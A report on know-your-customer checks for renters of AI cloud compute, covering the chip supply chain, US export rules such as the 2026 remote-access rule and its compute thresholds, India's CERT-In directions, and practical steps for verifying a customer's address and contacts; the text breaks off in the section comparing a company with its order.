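# Know-your-customer checks for rented cloud compute, and how they are evaded

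## What rented cloud compute is and why providers check who rents it

Cloud computing is the rental of computers over the internet. In its most basic form, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider maintains the processors, storage and network connections, and the customer decides what software to run on them. President Trump's Executive Order 13984, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), defines IaaS broadly. The definition covers part of a shared machine as well as a whole server, and free trials as well as paid accounts, as long as the customer can run software "that is not predefined". Someone using a chatbot is therefore not renting infrastructure, because the chatbot company has already chosen the software.

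Artificial intelligence has drawn governments' attention to the trade in rented cloud computing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers train and run the most advanced AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and that many rent this computing power, or "compute", because a site of that size costs so much to build. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a provider tries to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. When *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed such checks for AI compute, US cloud providers were not legally required to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced chips.

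### From the chip designer to the developer's customers

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells to some buyers directly. Others buy finished servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and others go through distributors, which mostly supply smaller hardware dealers and seldom sell to the company that will use the machine. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), there are only a few major distributors but a great many dealers, scattered around the world. Nvidia may therefore know the name of a chip's final owner, or it may know only the distributor that supplied the dealer.

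US export law does not require Nvidia to track its chips through every resale. Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what happens after a resale only if they have "knowledge" that the dealer intends to divert the goods. But under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Department of Commerce agency that administers export controls, a red flag (a warning sign in the transaction) creates a duty to ask questions, and an exporter may not deliberately avoid information that would raise a red flag.

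The server next needs a building with power and cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes the data centre, a physical space, from the data-centre operator, the actor responsible for it. The company that owns the servers may be neither landlord nor operator. An operator that leases out space signs a contract with the servers' owner and would normally know who that tenant is, how much space it takes and how much electricity it draws. The operator has no contract with the people who use the servers. Electricity use can indicate a large training run, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that these runs draw high power in a sustained and distinctive pattern, but it doesn't identify who is running it.

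The cloud provider comes next. The largest general-purpose providers, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, and CoreWeave is a prominent example. In March 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave had 250,000 of these chips in 32 data centres; by the time of its *2025 Annual Report* it had 43 data centres and more than 850 megawatts of active power. It buys from several server makers. *Primary documents*, an unsigned wiki that quotes the company's filings, puts the largest supplier's share of its purchases at 57% in 2023 and 23% in 2025, with Nvidia's chips inside the servers throughout. Nvidia also held 1.21% of CoreWeave's shares at the time of the Fortune report, so a chip designer can have ties to a cloud provider that do not appear in the sales contracts.

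How much a provider knows about a customer depends largely on the size of the contract. CoreWeave's committed contracts run for five years on average, and its backlog of them stood at $66.8 billion at the end of 2025. A provider knows who its customers are before it signs contracts like these, but a hyperscaler also serves people who rent one small virtual server for an afternoon and pay by card. In either case, the provider has billing information and basic technical data on how the customer uses the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish training a large model from running it, and to measure how much compute each used. To learn what data went into the training, the provider would need access to the customer's code and data.

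The customer may also have customers of its own. w.media's *CoreWeave's AI-focused strategy drives record US$ 5 billion revenue* (2026) lists AI laboratories, hyperscalers and software firms such as Cursor and Midjourney among CoreWeave's clients. A hyperscaler that rents chips from a neocloud can rent them out again, which makes it a reseller. The reseller signs one contract with its provider and another with the developer that rents from it. Developers in turn sell products, such as Cursor's coding assistant and Midjourney's picture generator. Users of these products have an agreement with Cursor or Midjourney and will probably never learn whose chips they are using.

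Six contracts can lie between Nvidia and the person whose request runs on the chip: Nvidia with the server maker, the server maker with the cloud provider, the data-centre operator with the provider, the provider with a reseller, the reseller with a developer, and the developer with the user. A distributor and a dealer would add more. Each party usually knows the customer it invoices and, beyond that, only what it asks for.

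### What a know-your-customer check asks

KYC began in banking as a defence against financial crimes such as money laundering and terrorist financing, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act and the USA PATRIOT Act require financial institutions to identify their customers and, when a customer is a company, its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Institutions must also scrutinise risky customers more closely, keep monitoring customers after the account opens, and report suspicious activity to the government. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, promotes common international standards.

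The precedent from banking is mixed. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers, some of whom split large transactions into pieces too small to report. One estimate put the cost of fighting financial crime in 2022 at $40.7 billion for US institutions alone. A scheme for AI compute should cost less, because far fewer providers have the capacity for the most advanced models than there are banks. But a compute provider normally cannot read the work that runs on its machines, whereas a bank handles the payments it has to judge.

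"Know your customer" covers four separate questions. The requirements that Egan and Heim suggest for compute providers fall under these questions as follows.

| Question | What a provider can ask for |
|---|---|
| Does the customer exist? | Proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number |
| Who controls it? | Directors, senior managers and beneficial owners, with birth dates, nationalities and identity numbers |
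| Who uses the capacity? | Details of any onward renting |
| What for? | A general description of the project, to compare with the amount and pattern of use |

The answers lower in the table are harder to confirm. Egan and Heim expect identity and ownership documents to be easy to obtain, since a company must already hold them for its bank, and a provider can compare them with government registers, though the documents could still be false. A customer's stated purpose is much harder to check, because providers pride themselves on protecting customers' privacy, and some sell "confidential computing" services designed to make it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data.

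A good answer to one question about a customer does not settle the next. A company can exist, have honest directors and still be renting on behalf of somebody else. Sellers of physical chips also need to know where the chip is, which Avellar and Grunewald treat separately from who the user is and what the use is. Location is a poor guide for rented compute, because the chip can sit exactly where the seller's paperwork puts it while a company on the other side of the world runs it.

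### Three reasons for checking

Governments want these checks for three purposes, and a check that serves one of them may do almost nothing for another.

The oldest of the three concerns is cyberattacks from rented servers. Executive Order 13984 describes foreign attackers who rent US machines, use them, then move to others and destroy the evidence before investigators can get information through the courts. It says foreign resellers make such access easier to obtain and harder to detect. The order therefore called for records of the customer's name, address, national identification number, means of payment, email and telephone, and the internet addresses used to log in, with dates and times. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally propose making providers verify foreign customers until three years later, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).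 Account size hardly matters for this purpose, since an attacker may need only one cheap server or a free trial. Providers need a check quick enough to apply to very many small accounts, and records that lead to a real person after the account is no longer active.

Renting compute also lets customers sidestep export controls without moving a chip. From October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a BIS rule of October 2023 extended the restriction to chips bound for other countries but meant for companies with headquarters in China or Macau. BIS had earlier advised, in a passage quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that supplying computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore,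 Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of the chips, and data centres there supplied the compute to China, though some of the hardware was probably smuggled onward too. Egan and Heim identified the gap in 2023 but argued against closing it with a blanket ban. They reasoned that a provider can switch off a rented chip at any moment, while nobody can recall an exported one, and that a ban would reduce US firms' market share and push China towards building its own. The US government has since chosen tighter limits in the remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026 according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). To apply these controls, a provider has to trace a customer's parent company, because a subsidiary in Singapore can give its true name, answer its telephone and pay on time without revealing who owns it.

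The third purpose is oversight of large AI training runs. Governments want to know when somebody is training a very powerful model, even if the customer is a well-known domestic company with nothing to hide. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, summarises a part of the 2024 proposal that would have US providers report foreign customers' training of large models that could help in cyberattacks. A summary on JD Supra shows that officials saw this as an extension of the older worry about rented servers. Egan and Heim would also cover domestic customers above a threshold of total computation, which a provider can calculate from the number of chips and the hours it bills for. Identifying such customers is easy, but the provider also has to measure how much computation they use and judge what it is for. Total computation is a crude measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*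 treats large training runs only as a stand-in for dangerous development, which nobody can yet define well enough to ban directly. Egan and Heim concede that some models far below any sensible threshold already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons.

A provider that checks passports thoroughly may therefore catch a hacker but approve the subsidiary of a Chinese company. A provider that traces every customer's owners may not know that a legitimate customer has started the largest training run in the country. If a provider checks only customers whose usage exceeds a high threshold, it will not check a hacker who rents one server.

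### The party that signs and the party that computes

All three purposes are harder to achieve because the provider verifies the party that signs the contract, and a different party may be using the compute. A reseller signs for developers whom the provider has never met, a subsidiary can sign for its parent, and a developer's account carries the requests of all its users. In each case, the provider can have complete and accurate records on the signatory and still not know who is using the chips.

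Most arrangements in which a customer rents compute for someone else are ordinary, which makes them hard to police. A hyperscaler that rents from a neocloud to serve its own clients signs the same kind of contract as a front company renting for a buyer that could not sign in its own name. A provider that refused every customer with customers of its own would lose much of its business, so it has to ask who the customer is renting for and decide how far to believe the answer.

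Officials have known this from the start. The 2021 order in the Federal Register already mentions verifying a "lessee or sub-lessee". A BIS rule of January 2026, also in the Federal Register, extends checks further down the chain by requiring, for certain chip exports to China, that the company that finally receives the hardware run its own rigorous KYC so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the remote-access rule covers both direct and indirect access, and that chip sellers are expected to gather information on their customers' customers.

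A single user can also be behind several signatures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer whom one provider turns away can spread its work over several providers or countries, so that each provider sees only a modest, unremarkable account. Providers could find such a customer by comparing their records, but Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict what they, as competitors, can tell each other.

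## Deciding which customers must be checked

As of December 2026, US law appears to impose no general duty on cloud providers to identify their customers. The existing duty comes from export controls, which require companies that sell advanced AI chips abroad, and the foreign data centres that run them, to find out whether a customer is a restricted company. A restricted company is one that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Country Group D:5 is the US list of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China for this purpose.

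An operator cannot identify the restricted companies until it has asked all its customers who their owners are, so a rule about Chinese renters also requires Norwegian renters to report their ownership.

### How the United States got here

The idea of choosing which customers to check by how much compute they use comes from Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal. They wanted providers to run full checks on customers whose total computation passed a threshold, and to report those customers to the government. Officials would set the threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers and revise it as chips and training methods improved.

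The government had started with a different concern, hackers using rented servers. Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to write identity rules for providers, but the order itself did not require providers to check anyone. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft rule in January 2024 that would have required US providers to collect identity details from foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. BIS does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the draft since. A proposed rule is not binding, so a US provider that collects those details today does so by choice or for another legal reason, such as screening against sanctions lists.

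Export control moved faster, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023. Its provision § 744.23(a)(3) of the export regulations requires a licence to ship advanced computing hardware anywhere in the world "for an entity" that is a restricted company. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence to buy chips that a Singaporean firm could buy without one.

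In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and for a while exporters were unsure whether older controls, including the 2023 requirement, still applied. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout and covered subsidiaries operating outside the listed countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). The subsidiary in Singapore therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but most of the industry seems to have thought that it could rent them without one.

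The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) also opened a narrow route for sales to China itself, setting conditions for licences to export chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. The law firm Pillsbury lists several of these conditions. A US laboratory not controlled by any company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country must test a sample from each batch. A seller may ship to China and Macau at most half as much of a product as it ships to customers for use in the United States. The company that finally receives the chips must also run its own KYC, and the application is supposed to identify the remote end users. The operator of a data centre in China must therefore check the renters, and US officials will probably find it hard to see how well it does so.

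The remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, followed ten months later. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, while BIS continued to collect comments until 19 January 2027.

### Who has to check whom

According to the summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. The factories must check who designed a chip, which has little to do with renting compute. A new provision, § 744.24, links the duties of exporters and data centres, the two groups that matter for rented compute.

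Section 744.24 regulates the movement of chips and does not mention cloud contracts as such. Anyone who exports chips from the United States, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are destined for a data centre that supplies, or will supply, more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller who strongly suspects that the chips are going to such a data centre cannot claim ignorance.

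The seller of the chips is therefore the first to check. It must obtain enough information about the data centre's KYC checks to show BIS, including whether restricted parties directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre will not supply this information, the seller must resolve that red flag before shipping. For shipments made without a licence, the seller must also tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's authorisation, and that the recipient must follow BIS's KYC guidance, according to an overview in National Law Review (2026).

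BIS also reaches data-centre operators, through an unusual definition of "transfer (in-country)" that includes a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one. Suppose an operator in Jakarta lawfully imports chips, rents them to Indonesian banks, and then signs a large contract with a restricted company. The chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, but in BIS's view they have been transferred, and the operator needs a licence. WilmerHale points out that this applies to anyone in possession of the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it, and that BIS made no exception for foreign data centres run by US companies. A hyperscaler's site in Singapore therefore has to make the same checks as a local neocloud's.

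Buying servers from a non-US manufacturer does not avoid the control. Under the usual *de minimis* rules, a foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled US content can fall outside US export law, but a re-exporter that knows of the restricted use cannot rely on those rules here. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that a server assembled abroad around Nvidia chips stays within the control.

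Sellers to some countries must also consider who the buyer is. The November rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. If the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, the seller needs no licence under this provision but must send BIS monthly reports naming the parties, their ultimate parents and the number of chips. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, where only transactions among preapproved entities are exempt. These licences concern where the hardware goes, so holding one does not establish who will rent it.

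### The two tests

BIS now applies two tests to a data centre's restricted customers, one based on the computing power they receive and the other on their share of the data centre. A customer can pass either test and fail the other.

The counting test is the new one, in § 744.24. BIS measures a chip's computing power as total processing performance (TPP), and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. A chip's TPP is the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second at its peak, in trillions, times two (each step is two operations), times the bit length of the numbers involved. For 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's H100, that is about 494.75 × 2 × 16, or 15,832.

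A licence is necessary once restricted companies have access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP). It takes 758 Nvidia H100s to exceed that threshold. National Law Review puts the equivalent at 574 of AMD's MI325X, 334 of Nvidia's B200 or 223 of its B300. Four of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks are therefore enough. The threshold is lower than the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.

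The second test comes from the 2023 provision, § 744.23(a)(3). In the preamble to the November rule, BIS writes that hardware is "for" a restricted company if that company remotely uses all or more than half of the data centre's computing capacity. This applies to data centres of any size. A restricted tenant using 51 of the 100 H100s in a small data centre meets the test at 807,432 TPP, about a fifteenth of the other threshold.

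Some worked cases show how far the two diverge.

| Data centre | Restricted tenants | Compute each receives (TPP) | More than 12,000,000? | More than 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | One, with 600 | 9,499,200 | No | Yes: 60% |
| 10,000 H100s | One, with 800 | 12,665,600 | Yes | No: 8% |
| 10,000 H100s | Two, with 400 each | 6,332,800 | Only if added together | No: 4% each |
| 1,000 H100s | Two, with 400 each | 6,332,800 | Only if added together | Only if added together: 40% each |

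An operator will want legal advice on the last two rows. Two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 chips each have 12,665,600 TPP between them, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule unclear on whether the operator must add them together. The wording suggests that it must, since § 744.24 covers compute supplied to "companies", in the plural, and WilmerHale describes the calculation as a count of what companies within the rule's scope receive. But BIS describes the 50% test in the singular, as concerning "an entity of concern" that is the primary user. On a literal reading, a data centre could rent 80% of its chips to restricted companies without triggering that test, as long as none of them was the primary user. A cautious operator will add such customers together under both tests, and may turn away lawful business as a result.

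A tenant cannot lower its count by splitting a contract between "linked data centers", because BIS adds up access across sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. If a restricted tenant has 500 H100s at one site and 300 at a linked site in another country, the operator must count 800. But the operator has no comparable way to count what the tenant rents from a competitor, so its total may cover only part of the tenant's compute.

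The sum also leaves out time, which is the law's largest departure from Egan and Heim's proposal. Their threshold was for total computation, which grows with every hour the chips run, whereas BIS counts capacity. A restricted company with 758 H100s for a week is therefore over the threshold, while one with 757 for a year is under it, even though the second has had 6.6 million chip-hours and the first only 127,000. If those 757 chips averaged 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, they would complete about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations in the year. That is close to the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Capacity is more practical to check, however, because an operator knows it when the customer signs, but can learn the total computation only over the following months.

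The 12,000,000 TPP threshold does not adjust automatically. As chips improve, fewer of them will be needed to reach it, so the control will tighten unless BIS raises the number.

### What falls outside

Data centres in the United States are the largest gap. According to National Law Review, § 744.24 does not cover them because a chip installed in Virginia has not left the country, and an in-country transfer is defined as a change within a *foreign* country. A Chinese company can therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without falling under § 744.24, though sanctions and other controls may still apply. If it rented the same number in Kuala Lumpur, it would be far over the threshold.

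The January 2024 draft would have covered the Virginia contract, because BIS aimed it at US providers with foreign customers. The November rule largely does the reverse, covering data centres abroad, and it is the only one of the two in force. One argument for putting foreign data centres first is that US courts and investigators can easily reach a US provider, which can then switch a customer off. But the provider has to know which customer to switch off, and the November rule does not require a US data centre to find out.

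BIS also excluded compute that a data centre supplies only for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to rank, filter or suggest products and content. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS to use the exclusion. BIS reasoned that recommenders do not pose the same threat to national security. The exclusion also spares a great deal of ordinary business, because large Chinese retail and video platforms serve customers worldwide.

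The requirement that the tenant use the chips "exclusively" for recommendations is also hard to enforce, because the tenant could later use the same chips to train a language model. The operator learns from the contract only what the tenant says it will do. To confirm it, the operator would have to inspect the workload, which it normally cannot do. Billing records and power use would be unlikely to reveal a small training run among the recommendation work.

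None of these rules requires a provider to tell the government that a domestic customer has begun a very large training run. Egan and Heim meant their threshold to reveal such runs whatever the customer's nationality, and wanted the government to intervene only against particular customers. US law instead selects customers by the nationality of their parent company and, above the line, forbids supplying them without a licence from BIS. BIS decides applications case by case, so this is not quite the blanket ban that Egan and Heim argued against, though how close it comes will depend on how many licences BIS issues.

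### Whether BIS had the power to do this

For most of the time cloud computing was growing, BIS told providers that it did not regulate the renting out of compute. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) dates that position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Timewell adds that under the 2009 opinion a provider did not need to ask the customer's nationality, though his source is a company column, which is weaker than the law firms' notes.

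BIS then sought a change in the law by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government restrict cloud access to controlled technology. Timewell reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill twice and that it stalled in the Senate both times. The bill would have kept the definition of "export" and added "remote access" as a separate category. WilmerHale finds it odd that BIS would ask Congress for a power it already had, and says the bill's fate leaves it unclear whether the statute supports every part of the new rule.

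The rule's origin is also odd. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue the rule.

BIS has a reasonable answer for new shipments. Export law has long made licences depend on what the buyer will do with the goods, and a seller that ships chips to a data centre in Malaysia is exporting them in the ordinary sense. BIS can say that it is regulating that shipment and asking only what the chips are for. The answer is much weaker for chips already in place. When an operator signs a new tenant, no hardware moves, so BIS has to call the signature a transfer. WilmerHale observes that BIS also expects data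 centres already serving restricted companies to obtain licences if they wish to continue, but that BIS does not identify the prohibition those licences would lift.

BIS also claims that much of this was illegal all along. According to the preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited" to cases in which the restricted company receives the chips, and also covered cases in which such a company was the buyer behind the transaction or the main remote user. BIS advises companies that violated the requirement under this reading to submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

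This reading is possible because the 2023 text says "for an entity", not "to an entity", and a data centre built and equipped for one Chinese tenant is arguably built for that tenant. The 2009 opinion need not contradict this reading, since it concerned the provider's service and the 2023 control concerns the hardware. But National Law Review notes that the text did not expressly mention rented compute. When BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, it also said that it would not enforce restrictions that would have curbed such services to China. Companies built data centres in South-East Asia on that understanding. A Morrison Foerster client alert calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable".

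An operator that has had a majority Chinese tenant since 2024 can now either report itself for something its own lawyers may believe was lawful, or stay silent and hope a court would reject BIS's reading. In either case, it needs to check customers who signed up years ago, because it has to know who its main users have been.

### Duties outside the United States

The US rule applies to data centres in Europe and Asia through the chips they use, regardless of local law. No comparable national duty to identify the renters of AI compute appears to be in force in the European Union, the United Kingdom or Singapore, although sanctions and ordinary export law apply in all three. The EU's AI Act places its duties for the largest models on the developer, who must notify the European Commission when a model passes the 10²⁵ mark. The cloud provider renting out the chips has no matching duty to check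 the developer. According to Timewell, Japan has the same gap that the United States had, because its export law covers goods, defined as movable property, and a server used from abroad does not move.

In the November rule, the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and threatens them with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, which gives other governments a reason to act. Malaysia may be the first to respond. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. The Vanguard USA is a small outlet and so far the only source for the claim. Such disclosures would help officials notice missing chips, but would not identify the companies renting the rest.

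## Verifying the registered address and the named contacts

An operator that needs to find a customer's parent company usually starts with a form on which the customer has entered a company name, an address and a contact. The registered address is the one the company has entered in the official company register. A named contact is a person the company says can answer for it, or a telephone number or email address given for that purpose. A dead address is any of these at which nobody can find or reach the company.

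Verification takes five steps. The provider collects the customer's identity data, checks it against the company register, tests whether the company occupies its registered address, contacts the named person through a channel the customer did not supply, and compares the company's size and history with its order. A provider can do the first two in minutes, largely with software. The other three take staff time and sometimes a site visit, so providers have a commercial reason to reserve them for large contracts.

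### Collecting the identity data

The fullest US list of identity data is in a draft rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2024. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. India has a list in force, in the *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) from CERT-In, its national agency for computer security incidents. The Indian list applies to data centres, cloud providers and companies that sell virtual private servers or virtual private networks.

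| | US proposal, 2024 (not in force) | India, 2022 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Full legal name, or business name with all trading names | Validated name |
| Address | Street address or principal place of business, country of incorporation, and where the customer will use the service from | Validated address |
| Contacts | Email and telephone | Validated contact numbers, and the email used at registration |
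| Payment | Card, account or wallet number, or an equivalent | Not listed |
| Internet addresses | Those used for access or administration, with dates and times | Those the customer receives or uses, and the one used at registration, with the time |
| Owners | Names of beneficial owners | "Ownership pattern" |
| Purpose | Not listed | Purpose of hiring the service |
| Records | Two years after the account closes or was last used | Five years after the customer leaves, or longer if the law requires |

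BIS would have required a provider to verify each foreign customer before opening the account, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The provider could have chosen its own method, with or without documents. It would also have needed a plan for customers it could not verify, such as refusing them, restricting what they could do or watching their accounts more closely. BIS left out the national identification numbers that the 2021 executive order had mentioned, because it thought verifying them would be unnecessary and unduly burdensome.

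CERT-In calls for "accurate" information throughout but uses the word "validated" only for names, addresses and contact numbers. An Indian provider must therefore record what a customer says it wants the servers for, but has no express duty to check the answer. Providers asked for time to build a way to validate customers, and CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) moved the start of that duty to 25 September 2022. When CERT-In issued the directions, a provider that broke them risked a fine of up to 100,000 rupees, up to a year's imprisonment for those responsible, or both. India's Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act of 2023 raised the maximum fine to 10 million rupees. However, CERT-In promises in its *FREQUENTLY ASKED QUESTIONS (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* to use the penalty reasonably and where the failure is deliberate.

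The directions do not tell a cloud provider how to validate an address. E2E Networks' *FAQs* describe how one Indian provider does it. At least one user in each customer account must link an Aadhaar number, the identity number that India issues to its residents. The account's administrator can nominate any colleague to do this, and the other users do not have to link theirs. If the nominated colleague leaves the company, they can withdraw their number only after someone else has linked one. This gives E2E a real person to trace after a cyberattack, but that person may be a junior employee, and an Aadhaar number does not show that the company occupies its registered address.

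Sign-up in the United States seems to involve less. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, industry respondents to a 2021 Commerce Department consultation said that providers collected no uniform set of data but normally required an email address and a means of payment. Such a sign-up would establish only that someone has access to the email account and that the payment method works. Practice may have changed since, and the summary does not separate hyperscalers from neoclouds, or either from marketplaces where owners of spare chips rent them out.

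Collecting more customer details would not cost much. BIS estimated that gathering and verifying one customer's details would take about 20 minutes of an operations manager's time, or $39. For a provider with 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year under the rule, that came to $3,894 to $38,940, plus a one-time $9,440 to design the procedure. The upper figure of 1,000 looks low for a hyperscaler. Twenty minutes is also enough only to look up a company and telephone it, not to visit its office.

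Everything on the form is still self-reported. Most of the 2024 draft's requirements did not apply if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, which gave foreign attackers a reason to claim to be American. BIS expected providers to use "reasonable due diligence" to check such claims. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, supported the draft's aim but predicted in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the measures would be ineffective. Some respondents had also told the department in 2021 that skilled attackers would get past identity checks.

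These critics are probably right about an attacker who needs one server for a day and already has stolen papers. A company that wants hundreds of chips for a year has a harder time, because it must negotiate a contract, pay large invoices and answer the provider's questions for as long as it rents.

### Matching the company to the register

The provider can use the customer's name and country of incorporation to find it in a company register. A typical entry gives the date of incorporation, the directors and the registered address, and often earlier names. The lookup takes a few minutes, or longer if nobody at the provider reads the register's language.

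The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists eleven red flags and seven recommended actions for sellers of AI chips in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued on 13 May 2025. BIS wrote the guidance for exporters, but a company that rents out chips can apply most of it to its own customers. BIS recommends asking a new customer for a copy of its business licence and checking when the company was incorporated, with "after October 2022" as the example. The US chip restrictions on China began that month, so a company incorporated later may have been set up to evade them.

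A provider can also compare the customer's registered address with those of parties on the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's combined list of restricted parties. BIS treats an identical or similar address as a red flag. This check is easy to automate, but it will also flag innocent tenants of large office buildings.

A match between an applicant's details and a public register shows that a company with those details exists, but not that the applicant is that company, because anyone can copy an entry from the register. The entry may also be wrong or out of date, since companies supply most of the information themselves. The 2024 draft would have required providers to repeat their verification periodically, which matters because a company can move its registered address after the provider has approved it.

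### Testing whether the company occupies the address

The Bureau of Industry and Security lists two kinds of address as warning signs. One is a residential address with no other location where the chips will be used, if the order is too large for personal use. The other is an address that is not a "unique storefront" for the company, such as a law office, a shipping company or a virtual office. A virtual office gives a company a postal address, and perhaps someone to answer the telephone, but no office space.

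A provider can first search for other businesses at the address and look at pictures of the building. It can also post a letter with a code for the customer to enter online. A correct code shows that the customer receives mail sent to the address, but not that it works there, because virtual offices also forward mail. Confirmation from the building's manager would be better evidence, but managers may refuse to discuss tenants for privacy reasons. In that case, the provider can ask the customer for its lease or for written permission to speak to the landlord.

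A visit to the registered address on a working day shows only whether people are working there that day. A company can rent a furnished office for a month, and a legitimate software company may have no office because everyone works from home. A visit also takes at least half a day and, for a foreign customer, requires travel or a local agent.

If the customer is itself a cloud provider, its data centre's address matters more than its office address. BIS's red flags include an unknown installation address and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and floor space for the servers. BIS advises sellers to get a written statement from the data centre that the customer may operate there, and preferably to visit the site or send an independent auditor. It recommends extra scrutiny for data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, because a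 site of that size may be able to train AI models for a company in a restricted country.

An ordinary renter receives no hardware at its office address. The provider needs the address to send legal notices and to know where to look for the people responsible if the account turns out to be a problem.

### Reaching the contact by another route

Most online services verify a contact by sending a code to the telephone number or email address on the form. A returned code proves that the applicant controls that number or address, but the applicant chose it, so the code is weak evidence that the company authorized the order. In its 2024 draft, BIS asked for comments on whether to make email or payment verification compulsory for everyone.

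The provider learns more if it finds the phone number itself, for example through a parent company's switchboard, a previous supplier, or the directors' details in the register. It should then ask whether the named person works for the company and whether the company knows about the order. For a large contract, it is also worth speaking to a director, who can confirm that the company intends to be bound. This takes a few calls, perhaps at inconvenient hours and in another language.

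In its 2025 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security suggests that sellers obtain a signed certification with the signatory's name, title, telephone number and email address. It lists a telephone number from the wrong country as one red flag. Checking for this can help catch careless applicants, but it would miss a local number that belongs to a stranger.

An unanswered call means little, because small companies often don't answer the phone. It is much stronger evidence of a problem if the person who answers has never heard of the company. If the named director answers and confirms the order, the provider has a real person who accepts responsibility. That person may still be acting on somebody else's instructions, which ownership tracing is meant to check.

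### Comparing the company with its order

A customer with a real office and a helpful director can still place an order that makes no sense for its business. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore recommends checking whether the customer's line of business fits the goods. It also lists warning signs in a company's history, including little or no online presence, no purchases of advanced chips before October 2022, and a sharp rise in purchases afterwards.

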